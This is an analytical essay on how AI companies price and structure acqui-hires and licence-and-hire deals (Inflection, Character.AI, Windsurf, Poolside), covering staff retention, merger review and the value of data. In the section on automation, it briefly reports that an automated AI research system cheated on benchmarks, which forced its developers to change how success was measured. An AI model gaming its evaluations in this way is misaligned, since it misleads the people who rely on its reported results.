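Zuckerberg said in 2010 that Facebook bought companies for their people. "Facebook has not once bought a company for the company itself," he told an audience, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Some of its purchases at the time were tiny. *Facebook Shops for Talent to Fight Google, Social Web Competitors* (Boulton, 2010) describes Octazen, which made software for importing contacts and whose two employees both became Facebook engineers. In April 2010 Facebook bought the photo-sharing service Divvyshot and put its co-founder to work on Facebook Photos. Two years later it bought another photo app, Instagram, for quite different reasons.

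In January 2014, weeks before the WhatsApp deal, Google bought DeepMind, a London research company with almost no product. The investment firm Heavybit puts the price at $500 million, a figure Google has not confirmed. If that is right, WhatsApp cost 38 times as much, so buyers in 2014 were already paying large sums for researchers, but far more for users.

DeepMind looks like a very good purchase for Google. Its AlphaFold system, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two DeepMind researchers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the unit now develops Google's Gemini models. Co-founder Demis Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). Google also paid for twelve years of salaries and compute, so the original team isn't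 responsible for all of these results.

A 2021 FTC study examined 616 purchases of at least $1 million that Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without reporting them to the antitrust authorities. According to Axios' *FTC releases findings on how Big Tech eats little tech* (2021), 79% included deferred or conditional pay for founders and key employees, and nearly 77% included non-compete clauses, which stop people from working for a competitor for a set time.

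Buyers use such terms in product deals too, so these figures can't show how many of the 616 were acqui-hires.

### Putting a price on a team

A buyer can price a team by comparing it with the next best way of getting the work done, usually hiring similar people one at a time. For example, an AI company that wants a startup's ten researchers, who have worked together for years, can compare the price of acquiring the team with the cost of hiring ten similar researchers individually.

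1. The company expects their work to bring in $60 million a year. Their pay is $20 million, leaving $40 million. Over four years at a 10% discount rate, that is worth $126.8 million today.
2. Hiring ten similar people individually would cost $5 million in recruiting and take a year, during which the company would get nothing.
3. The new hires would not know one another's strengths, so their work would bring in only $48 million a year. After pay, that leaves $28 million in each of the last three years.
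4. Hiring individually is therefore worth $58.3 million today, after recruiting costs. The most the company should pay for the startup is the difference, $68.5 million.

| What buying the team adds | Value today ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| A year's head start | 36.4 |
| Better work from people who know each other | 27.1 |
| Recruiting costs saved | 5.0 |
| Most the company should pay | 68.5 |

More than half of this amount is the value of time, so a company that is behind its competitors will pay more for the same ten people than one that can wait. If no similar researchers exist, the company has nothing to compare the team with, so the most it would pay rises to the full $126.8 million.

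Rival offers for the startup push its price up towards the ceiling, but rivals can also bid for the researchers directly, which can leave the startup's owners with less. If those bids add $1 million a year to the pay of every such researcher, the ceiling falls to $59.4 million, because the company starts paying the higher salaries a year earlier when it buys the team.

The value of working together is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The management scholar J. Daniel Kim reviews some evidence for it in *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), citing studies in which a group of inventors or founders unexpectedly lost a member and those who remained performed much worse for a long time. He also points out that an outsider often can't tell who in a startup did the good work. Acquiring the whole team avoids missing the best engineer, though it also brings in any who contributed little.

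*Acqui-hires*, a study of what happens to acquired teams, found that buyers tended to keep a team together when its know-how was disruptive and to disperse it otherwise. A buyer that plans to spread ten engineers across ten departments should pay nothing extra for their experience of working together.

### Why investors get a share

If the engineers quit and joined the buyer without a sale, the startup's investors would get nothing. The buyer fears informal punishment for hiring them this way, and the engineers have their own reasons to avoid it. In Carnegie Council's *The Ethics of "Acqui-hires"* (2012), the legal scholar John Coyle lists their reputation with investors, loyalty to people who had backed their idea, and the prestige of having sold a company to Facebook or Google. A founder who hopes to raise money again has a practical reason to protect that reputation.

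The buyer cares mainly about the total cost, but how it divides the money matters a great deal to everyone else. Suppose investors put $15 million into a startup for 40% of its shares. As is usual, they can choose in a sale between getting their $15 million back before other shareholders are paid and taking 40% of the proceeds. A buyer will spend $50 million in total.

| Price of the shares ($ millions) | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive at once | Founders and staff receive if they stay |
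|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 45 |

The buyer prefers the last line, since money paid to investors does nothing to keep an engineer. The founders may well prefer it too, and they often negotiate their own pay along with the company's price. Investors can resist because they usually have a vote on the sale.

Coyle and Polsky called this split the most significant issue in negotiating an acqui-hire. In 2013 they found no settled custom for dividing the money, but predicted that giving investors their money back would become the norm, as in the second line. They also proposed contract terms that would give investors more.

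### Pay offers to individuals

In 2025 Meta tried to build a leading AI laboratory largely by making offers to individual researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even higher annual pay. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that only a few leadership posts would come with $100 million, and that this was total compensation, according to 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Both men had an interest in the number, since Altman was trying to keep his staff and Meta had other employees who might ask for the same.

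The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab who had earlier worked at Meta for 11 years. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could have been worth up to $1.5 billion with the highest bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's shares, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Tulloch turned it down, then joined Meta a few months later on terms that neither side disclosed, so the $1.5 billion is evidence only of what Meta was prepared to offer.

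Even so, the offer was three times the price Heavybit gives for all of DeepMind. It would also have paid for 200 acqui-hires at the top of the usual price range from 2009 to 2013.

Such numbers are less strange given how much compute a leader controls. If someone who avoids wasting 5% of a $1 billion annual compute budget is worth about $190 million over five years, someone worth $1.5 billion would have to avoid wasting 5% of about $8 billion a year. Meta spends far more than that, but one person's judgement is unlikely to affect so much of it.

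These are also the offers that made the news, so they are a poor guide to what most AI engineers earn or what an ordinary team costs.

### How many acquired workers leave

A company that pays for a team expects its members to stay for a while. Kim tested whether they do, using US Census records that link workers to their employers. He identified 3,700 high-tech startups that other companies bought between 1990 and 2011, and compared the 230,000 acquired workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired normally in the same year. In his main comparison, he matched the two groups by earnings, age and gender.

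Kim found that 34% of acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of comparable regular hires. The gap then narrowed, apparently because those who disliked the new employer had already left. Over three years, acquired workers were about 15% more likely to leave than the regular hires.

His explanation is that most startup employees have no say in who buys their company. To test this, he scored each company by how often its departing employees went to other young companies. When the startup scored higher than its buyer, its workers were more likely to leave after the sale. The same difference in scores hardly affected regular hires, who had chosen to move.

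High earners, the people a buyer would most want to keep, normally leave less often than others, but among acquired workers they left more often, starting in the second year. Each earlier startup purchase a company had made was associated with a 0.9 percentage point drop in departures due to poor fit, though experienced buyers were no better at avoiding startups that didn't suit them.

Some of those who left may have been dismissed, but the records don't distinguish dismissals from resignations. Kim excluded workers who had spent less than two quarters with the buyer, and found that leavers from the two groups were about equally likely to become unemployed. Buyers also lost no more staff from startups with patents than from those without. If buyers had commonly taken the technology and fired the engineers, they would have lost more staff from the startups with patents. Dismissals are therefore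 unlikely to explain most of the gap.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached the same main result from a different set of data, which covered more than 30 million résumés and two decades of acquisitions of venture-backed companies. Both studies cover technology startups in general, so their rates may not hold for a small AI laboratory whose staff all receive large retention packages.

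Departures on this scale greatly reduce the price a company should pay for a team. In the example of the ten researchers, suppose 34% of the team leaves after the first year, compared with 12% of researchers hired individually. If each departure reduces the group's contribution proportionally, the most the company should pay falls from $68.5 million to $42.6 million. It falls further if the others relied on the people who leave.

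*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* (Kim, 2024), the later version of the research, found that the gap was smaller when the founders stayed, when workers had been at the startup longer, and when the buyer kept the startup as a separate unit. Keeping a founder may therefore be worth more than the founder's own work. But a separate unit is less useful to a buyer that wants the engineers to improve its existing products.

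### When the leaders go

Kim's main analysis excludes founders, and the evidence on leaders of AI startups is still limited to a handful of cases. In the most expensive case, in August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology and required Noam Shazeer, a co-founder of the startup, to return to Google (Quartz, 2026). He left for OpenAI in June 2026, about 22 months later.

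Google got nearly two years of work from Shazeer and still has its licence. But if it paid mainly to have him work for Google rather than a competitor, it has lost most of that benefit to a competitor.

Some people whom companies recruited directly have left just as fast. In July 2025 Zuckerberg named 11 key people at Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. One of them, Jiahui Yu, left to start a company in August 2026, after 14 months, and Ruoming Pang had also gone by then. Tulloch announced his departure in September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed it until Meta launched its Muse assistant. Meta still got something for its money, since Yu's team had released the company's first Muse models before he left. A year of the right person's work can be worth a great deal in a field that moves this quickly.

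Hassabis's twelve years in charge of DeepMind are the obvious counterexample. But other DeepMind researchers have left, including David Silver, one of its earliest employees, who founded a startup, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and went to Anthropic.

Investors appear to care about such moves. *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026) attributes a fall of more than 5% in Google's shares to the news about Shazeer and Jumper, although markets around the world were also falling. The shares lost more than 4% in August on the day Google announced that Hassabis was stepping back and that its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving. Google is worth trillions of dollars, so either drop is far larger than any plausible value of a few people's work. Investors probably took the departures as a sign that Google was falling behind.

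### What retention pay can and cannot do

Most retention pay comes as shares that staff receive in stages, a process called vesting. Suppose a researcher gets $40 million of the buyer's shares, a quarter of them at the end of each year. If she left before the end of the first year, she would forfeit all $40 million. Just after the first year she would forfeit $30 million, and just after the third, $10 million. A rival has to make up whatever she would lose, so she becomes cheaper to hire away every year.

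Kim suspects that high earners waited until the second year to leave because many share plans pay nothing before the first anniversary. A buyer can keep people longer by paying most of the money at the end, as Amazon reportedly did with Decart's founders. It then has to promise more in total, because people value distant and uncertain payments less.

Kahn reports that Google gave leading DeepMind researchers special stock awards that vest faster than usual, to stop rivals from luring them away. Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but it also lets employees leave sooner without forfeiting any of the award.

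Retention pay is least effective when competitors' shares may rise sharply. Kahn notes that Shazeer and Jumper could gain far more from stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic than from staying at Google. He still doubts that money was their main reason for leaving, and neither has explained his decision publicly. Shazeer had reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal, so another $10 million would be unlikely to keep him at Google if he wanted to leave.

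Some people leave because the buyer won't pursue their ideas. Kim (2020), in *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship*, found that an acquisition substantially increases the rate at which a startup's employees go on to start companies. Yu said he was leaving Meta to work on something important that few people were exploring. An employer losing someone this way can at least invest in the new company, as Google is doing with Dean's.

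California courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete clauses against employees, though the law makes an exception for owners who sell their business. A buyer there may therefore be able to hold a founder to a non-compete by purchasing the company, but it can do little to stop the other engineers from leaving.

### Whether automation makes people cheaper

A buyer that pays for five years of someone's work is also betting that AI will not soon be able to do it. The work most at risk is the kind a computer can check. Kahn describes a system from Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that aims to automate AI research. The system proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments to test them, and adopted the ideas that worked. It set new records on three benchmarks, including one for speeding up kernels, where it improved processing time by 18% across 235 tasks.

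Kernels are part of what Amazon bought from Decart. If a company can improve its kernels by running an AI system for a few weeks, it has much less reason to pay billions for engineers who do this by hand.

In the example of the ten researchers, suppose AI tools let a newly hired group become productive in three months and do work as good as the established team's. Buying the team would then give the company a head start of only three months, and the team's experience of working together would add no value. The most the company should pay would fall from $68.5 million to about $14 million, even though the team is as good as before.

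The same tools could make the people who direct the work more valuable. Suppose a research leader directs $20 million of work a year, and her choice of projects makes it 10% more productive than her replacement's would. She adds $2 million a year. If AI lets her direct $200 million of work, the same judgement adds $20 million, and rival companies have a reason to bid more for her. A few leaders could then receive very high pay even as prices for everyone else fall.

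The disagreement is about how soon AI can also choose the projects. Recursive's tasks had clear goals and results that its system could measure quickly. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the most important question was whether the approach would work where goals are vaguer and testing is slower. Recursive's system also found ways to cheat on the benchmarks, so the company had to change how it measured success. Someone who can tell a real improvement from a fake one is very valuable as long as AI systems can't do this reliably.

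The leader in the example may not keep her advantage for long. If it lasts five years, it is worth about $76 million today at a 10% discount rate. If AI matches her judgement after two years, her advantage is worth $35 million. In that case, a buyer that had promised her $50 million would have overpaid, even if she stayed and worked as well as ever.

For the next few years, I think the case for paying more for a few leaders is stronger than the case for paying more for whole teams.

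## Deals that license the technology and hire the staff

In a licence-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acqui-hire, a company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its leading people without buying the startup, which continues to exist. Hutchinson (2026) calls the result "practically an acquisition" in *The Rise of the Pracquisition*. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Nvidia have all made deals of this kind.

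### How the money moves

The details vary, but most of these deals have the same four steps:

1. The buyer pays the startup for a licence to its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the startup may license the same technology to others.
2. The startup keeps part of the fee to run on and pays the rest to its shareholders, as a dividend or by buying back their shares.
3. The buyer gives new contracts to the people it wants, often with large share awards that they receive over several years.
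4. The startup carries on as the same legal entity, with its users, products, debts and remaining staff.

Buyers pay for a licence even though the staff are free to leave, partly because the startup owns the code they wrote and could sue a buyer that used it without permission. Hutchinson emphasises another reason, which is that the startup's directors could face claims from their own investors if they let a whole team leave and got nothing in return. A licence fee gives the investors some money and the directors a defence.

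A deal's structure can change who gets paid even if the buyer spends the same amount. Suppose investors put $100 million into a startup for half its shares. The leaders and engineers a buyer wants own 30%, and the other staff own 20%. The buyer can spend $1 billion on the whole company, or $500 million on a licence and $500 million on employment contracts. If it chooses the licence, the startup pays out $400 million of the fee and keeps $100 million. Another company later buys the startup, including the $100 million it kept, for $150 million.

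| Who receives the money ($ millions, before tax) | Whole company sold | Licence and hire | Licence and hire, after the rest is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 500 | 200 | 275 |
| Staff the buyer hires | 300 | 620 | 665 |
| Other staff | 200 | 80 | 110 |

Staff hired in these deals get more than twice what an ordinary sale would have paid them, but they must stay with the buyer to collect most of it. Everyone else gets about half of what they would have received in an ordinary sale.

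The investors as a group still make a profit, but some may lose money. Suppose one joined late and paid $60 million for a tenth of the company, and its share comes to $55 million. In a sale, its contract would normally have let it take its $60 million back before other shareholders were paid. Hutchinson points out that a licence often doesn't trigger such clauses, because nobody has sold the company. She suggests that investors rewrite their contracts to cover licence-and-hire deals, or demand the right to start an auction when a founder proposes such a deal.

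Licensing a startup's technology and hiring its staff can cost more in tax than buying its shares. In a share sale, the buyer pays the shareholders directly. A licence fee is income to the startup, and an American startup may owe 21% federal tax on that income before it pays shareholders anything, unless it has past losses to deduct.

### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Three deals in 2024 established the pattern.

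| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March | $650 million | Almost all the staff, including co-founder Mustafa Suleyman | The company and its chatbot, Pi |
| Amazon and Adept, June | Undisclosed, but investors recovered the $414 million they had put in | The founders and much of the core engineering team | The company and its AI models, under new managers |
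| Google and Character.AI, August | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer and several other key staff | The company, its chatbots and their users |

Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the mass hiring of its staff. Hutchinson cites an estimate that Inflection's early investors would get back 1.5 times their $225 million and later ones 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those returns would total almost $1.8 billion, nearly three times what Microsoft paid. Inflection may have had unspent cash to add, or the estimate may cover only some investors, so the multiples are an unreliable guide to what they all received.

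In its deal with Character.AI, Google hired the staff and left about 20 million monthly users with the startup. Facebook, by contrast, acquired 30 million users and 13 employees when it bought Instagram. At the $24 to $33 a user that Facebook paid or offered for Instagram, Character.AI's users would have cost $480 million to $660 million.

Google may have valued Character.AI's users at much less because it already reached billions of people and a chatbot lacks Instagram's network effect. The service also carried legal risk. Families who blamed its chatbots for harm to their children later sued both Character.AI and Google, even though Google had left the company independent.

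The licence seems to have mattered less to Google than Shazeer did. Hutchinson quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people working on AI at Google said they didn't know what the company would do with the technology. That is fairly strong evidence that Google made the deal for talent, and much better evidence than the form of the deal.

### Windsurf

Windsurf, which makes an AI code editor, is the most useful case for comparing deals for people with deals for products, because two companies bought different parts of it within four days.

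In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf outright for about $3 billion. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI gave it access to OpenAI's technology, and Windsurf reportedly didn't want that access to extend to its own technology, since Microsoft sells a competing coding tool. After hearing of the planned sale, Anthropic cut back Windsurf's access to its Claude models, which were popular with Windsurf's users.

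OpenAI's exclusive right to negotiate with Windsurf expired on Friday, 11 July. Google announced the same day that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers. Google paid $2.4 billion for the hires and a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology, and took no shares in the company. About 40 people moved to Google. About 200 stayed at Windsurf, where Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive.

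On Monday, Cognition, the startup behind the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf, including the editor, the brand, the remaining staff and more than 350 business customers. Windsurf had $82 million of annual recurring revenue, more than Cognition had. Cognition didn't disclose the price, but press reports put it at about $250 million.

Google therefore paid nearly ten times as much as Cognition. Dividing Windsurf's value in proportion to the two payments, with 91% for the people and 9% for the product, overstates the value of the people for three reasons.

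TechCrunch reported that about half of the $2.4 billion went to Windsurf's investors, who had put in roughly $243 million, and half to pay packages for the 40 or so staff who joined Google. If only the pay packages count as spending on people, the share of the two deals spent on people falls from 91% to 45%. The true figure is probably in between, because the investors' half paid for both the use of Windsurf's technology and the investors' consent to losing the team.

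Cognition also bought the business at a very bad time for the seller. The founders had left on Friday, customers had reason to worry and the remaining staff could have resigned at any time. Cognition reportedly paid about three times recurring revenue. At 20 times revenue, the multiple for the independent transcription startup in the earlier example, the business would have been worth $1.6 billion. Windsurf might not have been worth that multiple, but OpenAI had been willing to pay about 37 times July's revenue for the whole company.

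The third problem is that the founders and the product were worth more together than apart. OpenAI's $3 billion offer for the company allows a rough estimate. Without its leaders and the exclusive use of its technology, the company was worth $250 million, which suggests that the leaders and exclusivity were worth $2.75 billion. But Google paid $2.4 billion without getting the product or its customers, which suggests that the product and customers were worth $600 million. The two estimates add up to $3.35 billion, more than the whole company. Some of the value depended on having both pieces, so the order in which buyers took them determined which one seemed to contain that value.

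These numbers come from different buyers with different plans, so they don't establish the product's exact value. Even $600 million would be only a fifth of OpenAI's offer. Windsurf's leaders were very valuable to Google, but the prices make the rest of the company look less valuable than it was.

Cognition's actions after the purchase support a higher estimate of the product's value. Three weeks after the deal, it reportedly dismissed 30 of Windsurf's staff and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so. It kept the editor and the customers, and said in September that Windsurf's recurring revenue had more than doubled.

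### Poolside

Nvidia's deal with Poolside, a startup that builds AI models for programming, followed the same steps, except that the founders did not join Nvidia. Dina (2026) reported the terms in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, based on a letter Poolside sent to its investors in August. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 of its staff. It would also invest $1 billion in the remaining company. 杨 reported in *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, that Bloomberg's sources gave the same main terms.

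Poolside told its investors that the deal was "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire". Its three founders are staying, and the company plans to distribute the $6 billion to investors by the end of 2027. Sacra counts about $626 million of funding, so shareholders could receive nearly ten times what investors put in, though any later investment would lower that multiple.

Nvidia's $6 billion fee goes to Poolside's shareholders. It works out to $55 million for each of the 109 engineers, but their new salaries and share awards come on top of it. Nvidia also gets software that it can use whether or not the engineers accept its offers.

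The investment terms value the remaining company at $12 billion before the new money, twice the licence fee. Nvidia could agree to an inflated valuation at little cost, so the figure is weak evidence that Poolside, unlike Windsurf, kept most of its value. Nvidia's $1 billion buys about 7.7% of the company. If the rest of Poolside were worth only $3 billion before the investment, that stake would be worth about $310 million, and Nvidia would have overpaid by $690 million in a $7 billion deal. Groq, for comparison, raised money in August at a $3.5 billion valuation, half its value before its own deal with Nvidia.

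Poolside had a strong reason to agree. It had about six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 graphics chips, according to Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn't Buy* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal account of the letter. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. Poolside also told investors that it could not get enough Nvidia hardware to compete alone, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Pays $6 Billion to License Poolside AI Model-Development Software*.

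The engineers who accept Nvidia's offers will work on Nemotron, its family of models that anyone can download. Nvidia gains from good free models because the people who run them need chips. This is synergy in the ordinary sense, created by the software and the engineers together.

### Speed and merger review

A buyer may choose a licence-and-hire deal because it wants only the people, or because it wants to close quickly and avoid a merger investigation. Under American law, companies must notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets and then wait, usually for 30 days. An investigation takes much longer, averaging nearly a year for significant cases, according to research cited by Hutchinson. Hiring people does not require notification, and taking a non-exclusive licence usually does not either.

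In the example of the ten researchers, a year's head start made up more than half of the most a company should pay for the team. A buyer facing a year-long investigation could therefore lose much of what it wanted before the deal closed. Google could tolerate the year it waited to complete its purchase of Wiz because Wiz kept selling security software in the meantime, but researchers who don't know who will employ them next year may leave.

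The authorities may also block the deal. Hutchinson gives an example from publishing, where Penguin Random House agreed in 2020 to buy Simon & Schuster from Paramount Global for $2.2 billion. A court stopped the purchase nearly two years later, and Penguin had to pay Paramount $200 million. Large technology firms, several of them already fighting antitrust cases, have more reason than most to expect a challenge.

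Suppose a buyer would gain $3 billion from owning a startup outright, including $500 million from its product. It would gain $2.5 billion at once by licensing the technology and hiring the staff. If an ordinary purchase has a 25% chance of failing in court, the expected gain from attempting it is $2.25 billion, even before counting the delay. The buyer would choose the licence and hiring even though it also wanted the product. An outsider who saw it leave the product behind would wrongly conclude that the product was worthless to it.

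The structure of a deal is also a poor guide to what the buyer wanted. Meta bought Conductor, a small company, outright, although it seems to have wanted mainly the team. Nvidia clearly wanted Groq's technology, which it soon used in a product, but it licensed the technology instead of buying the company.

Deal size and antitrust risk explain the choice between a license-and-hire deal and a full acquisition better than a preference for talent does. A small purchase rarely leads to a long investigation, so the buyer can take the whole company and discard what it doesn't need.

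But merger review can't be the whole explanation, because the same firms still make large ordinary purchases. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia could have hired Hugging Face's engineers and licensed its software, but the developers who use the site would have stayed with Hugging Face. A licence-and-hire deal works best when the buyer doesn't need assets that are hard to copy, such as a site's users.

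Amazon's deal with Decart falls between the two forms, since Amazon is hiring the founders but buying the core technology outright.

### What the authorities have decided

European authorities have taken the view that a licence-and-hire deal can count as a merger. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft had taken on Inflection's team and its know-how along with the right to use Inflection's technology. But the authority cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot had very few British users and its models weren't strong enough for their loss to harm competition much.

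The European Commission likewise regarded the Inflection deal as a takeover in substance, but Inflection's turnover was too small to trigger an automatic review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway. They withdrew their requests in September 2024 after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that countries can't refer deals they have no power to review themselves. The Commission therefore never decided whether the deal harmed competition.

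That November, Germany's authority also found that it could not review the deal. It concluded that German merger law could cover such a deal, but that Inflection did too little business in Germany. An AI startup can be worth billions while selling almost nothing in a given country, so this gap could shield many similar deals from review. Some member states can partly close it by calling in small deals and referring them to the Commission.

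The American authorities have opened several inquiries but haven't blocked or undone any of the deals described here. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began examining the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024. Hutchinson believes both inquiries stalled after the change of administration. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Bloomberg that the agency was looking at whether companies structure such deals to avoid review, 许 writes in another Wallstreetcn report, *规避反垄断审查？*.

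The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia and Groq has gone furthest. The department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and could seek fines, but Stanciuc reported that it is unlikely to try to unwind the deal. By September it had reached no conclusion.

The department can disregard an arrangement meant to avoid notification, but it still has to show that Nvidia acquired something. Stanciuc explains that the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The department would have to argue that the licence and the hiring together amounted to a merger, which is roughly what the British authority decided about Inflection.

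A fine alone would do little to discourage these deals. In 2025, the maximum fine for failing to notify regulators of a merger was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million for a full year, which is about 0.1% of a $20 billion deal. An order to undo the deal would deter companies, but it is hard to see how a court could send engineers back to a company they had chosen to leave.

The Groq inquiry doesn't seem to have deterred Nvidia. In October it was in early talks to buy Reflection AI, another developer of AI models, or to increase its $800 million stake. Nvidia might instead take the startup's staff and technology in a way that avoids a lengthy review, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026).

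### Gains and losses for everyone else

The best argument for these deals is that many of the startups had no better choice. Adept would otherwise have had to keep raising money for ever more expensive models. Its investors had hoped for far more than getting their money back, but many failed startups return nothing. The technology can also survive. Nvidia's resources helped Groq's designs reach customers sooner, and Character.AI's users kept their chatbots.

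Quick repayment also has some value to investors, who can put the money into another company. Hutchinson notes that Inflection's later investors got back only 1.1 times their money, but they got it back so soon that they would have earned about 14% a year.

The strongest case against the deals concerns competition. In *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit*, an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that they let dominant firms absorb possible rivals without anyone checking the effects. She gives the example of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers. After Meta took a 49% stake in Scale in 2025 and hired its chief executive, OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest customer, stopped buying from it because they feared that Meta would learn about their work. Scale remained legally independent but became much less useful to Meta's competitors.

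A deal removes less competition if the startup could not have kept competing anyway. Adept and Poolside both lacked the money or chips to keep up, so the market may have lost little when their engineers left. But a startup's lack of money can also be a reason to want a review, since investigators could ask whether a smaller buyer, such as Cognition in Windsurf's case, would have rescued it.

Siegel Singh also worries about staff. People accept lower salaries at startups partly in the hope of sharing in a sale. Suppose an engineer owns 0.1% of the startup in the payout example, and it has a one in ten chance of succeeding. If success always means an ordinary sale, her shares are worth $100,000 on average. If half of the successes are licence-and-hire deals in which the buyer doesn't hire her, they are worth $77,500. The engineer would reasonably want a higher salary to make up the difference,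 or take a job at Google instead. Siegel Singh adds that startup employees who do well from a sale often use the money to found their own companies.

There is not yet much evidence that this has reduced the supply of founders, engineers or venture capital. Contracts could also fix the problem fairly easily. Some Windsurf employees who had joined within the previous year reportedly received nothing from Google's $2.4 billion. When Cognition then bought Windsurf, it gave every remaining employee a share of the proceeds and let them keep shares they hadn't yet earned.

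## What proprietary data adds to a price

The owner of a dataset can sell copies to several companies and keep the original, whereas an engineer usually works for one employer at a time and a network is worth most with all its users in one place. A company that wants data should therefore normally license it. Buying the owner makes sense only when the buyer wants to keep the data from competitors, needs a continuing supply of new data, or needs to direct the people who produce it.

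### A copy or the whole company

When the discussion site Reddit filed to go public in February 2024, it disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. Google was reportedly paying about $60 million a year to train AI models on Reddit's posts. If Google kept renewing on those terms, five years of access would have a present value of $227 million at a 10% discount rate. In March, investors valued the whole company at about $6.4 billion.

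An owner would also get Reddit's advertising business, so the fair comparison is between net costs. Suppose Google had offered 30% more than Reddit's value at listing.

| | License for five years ($ millions) | Buy Reddit ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 227 | 8,320 |
| Value of the business, without Google's own fees | 0 | 6,173 |
| Net cost | 227 | 2,147 |

Reddit is worth $227 million less to Google than to other shareholders, because Google would be paying its licence fees to itself. Buying Reddit would cost $1.9 billion more than licensing its data. An exclusive licence would cost Google at least another $227 million if one other AI company was willing to pay Reddit the same fee, but that is still far less than the purchase. Buying would make sense only if Google feared losing access altogether, or could run the site much more profitably than its current managers.

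### WhatsApp's data

Some analysts in 2014 thought data explained WhatsApp's price better than its revenue did. Institutional Investor put the final price at $21.9 billion and cited Darren Hayes of Pace University, who pointed out that an app always collects some data, even if it encrypts messages. WhatsApp had location information on tens of millions of people. It was also popular in countries where Facebook was weaker, including parts of Europe where new privacy laws were making data harder to collect.

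Facebook never got WhatsApp's most revealing data, the content of messages. By April 2016, WhatsApp had encrypted all messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them, and Facebook could not search them for things people might want to buy. It could still get phone numbers, device details and records of when people used the app. A phone number is valuable because it can link a WhatsApp account to a Facebook profile, and an advertiser can learn much more from the two together than from either alone.

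In 2014, while the European Commission was reviewing Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook told it that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. In August 2016, WhatsApp changed its terms to allow such matching. The Commission concluded that the matching had been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. In May 2017, it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information. The approval stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts.

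The fine was less than 1% of the purchase price, so it would hardly have discouraged a buyer who thought the data was worth billions. But the data was probably worth less than that. Facebook paid $10.9 billion more than KPMG's estimate of WhatsApp's standalone value. To earn that back over ten years at a 10% discount rate, the data would have needed to add about $1.8 billion a year to Facebook's profit, equal to 14% of its 2014 revenue. Phone numbers and usage records might have improved its ads a little, but Facebook already knew a great deal about the people who used both apps.

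### How much another dataset improves a model

AI developers want data mainly to train models. For ordinary text, researchers can estimate what more of it adds. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

prediction error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain with an unlimited amount of both. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. A 2024 replication by Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and You corrected some of the estimates and put β at about 0.37. Three of the four later founded Mechanize, the startup whose team Google hired in 2026.

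With that β, doubling the text reduces the last term by about 22%. But an archive for sale is usually small compared with what a developer already has. If it adds 1% to the total, the last term falls by only 0.4%. A developer that has balanced model size against data could get almost the same improvement by using the extra compute to train a slightly larger model, so it has little reason to pay much for the text.

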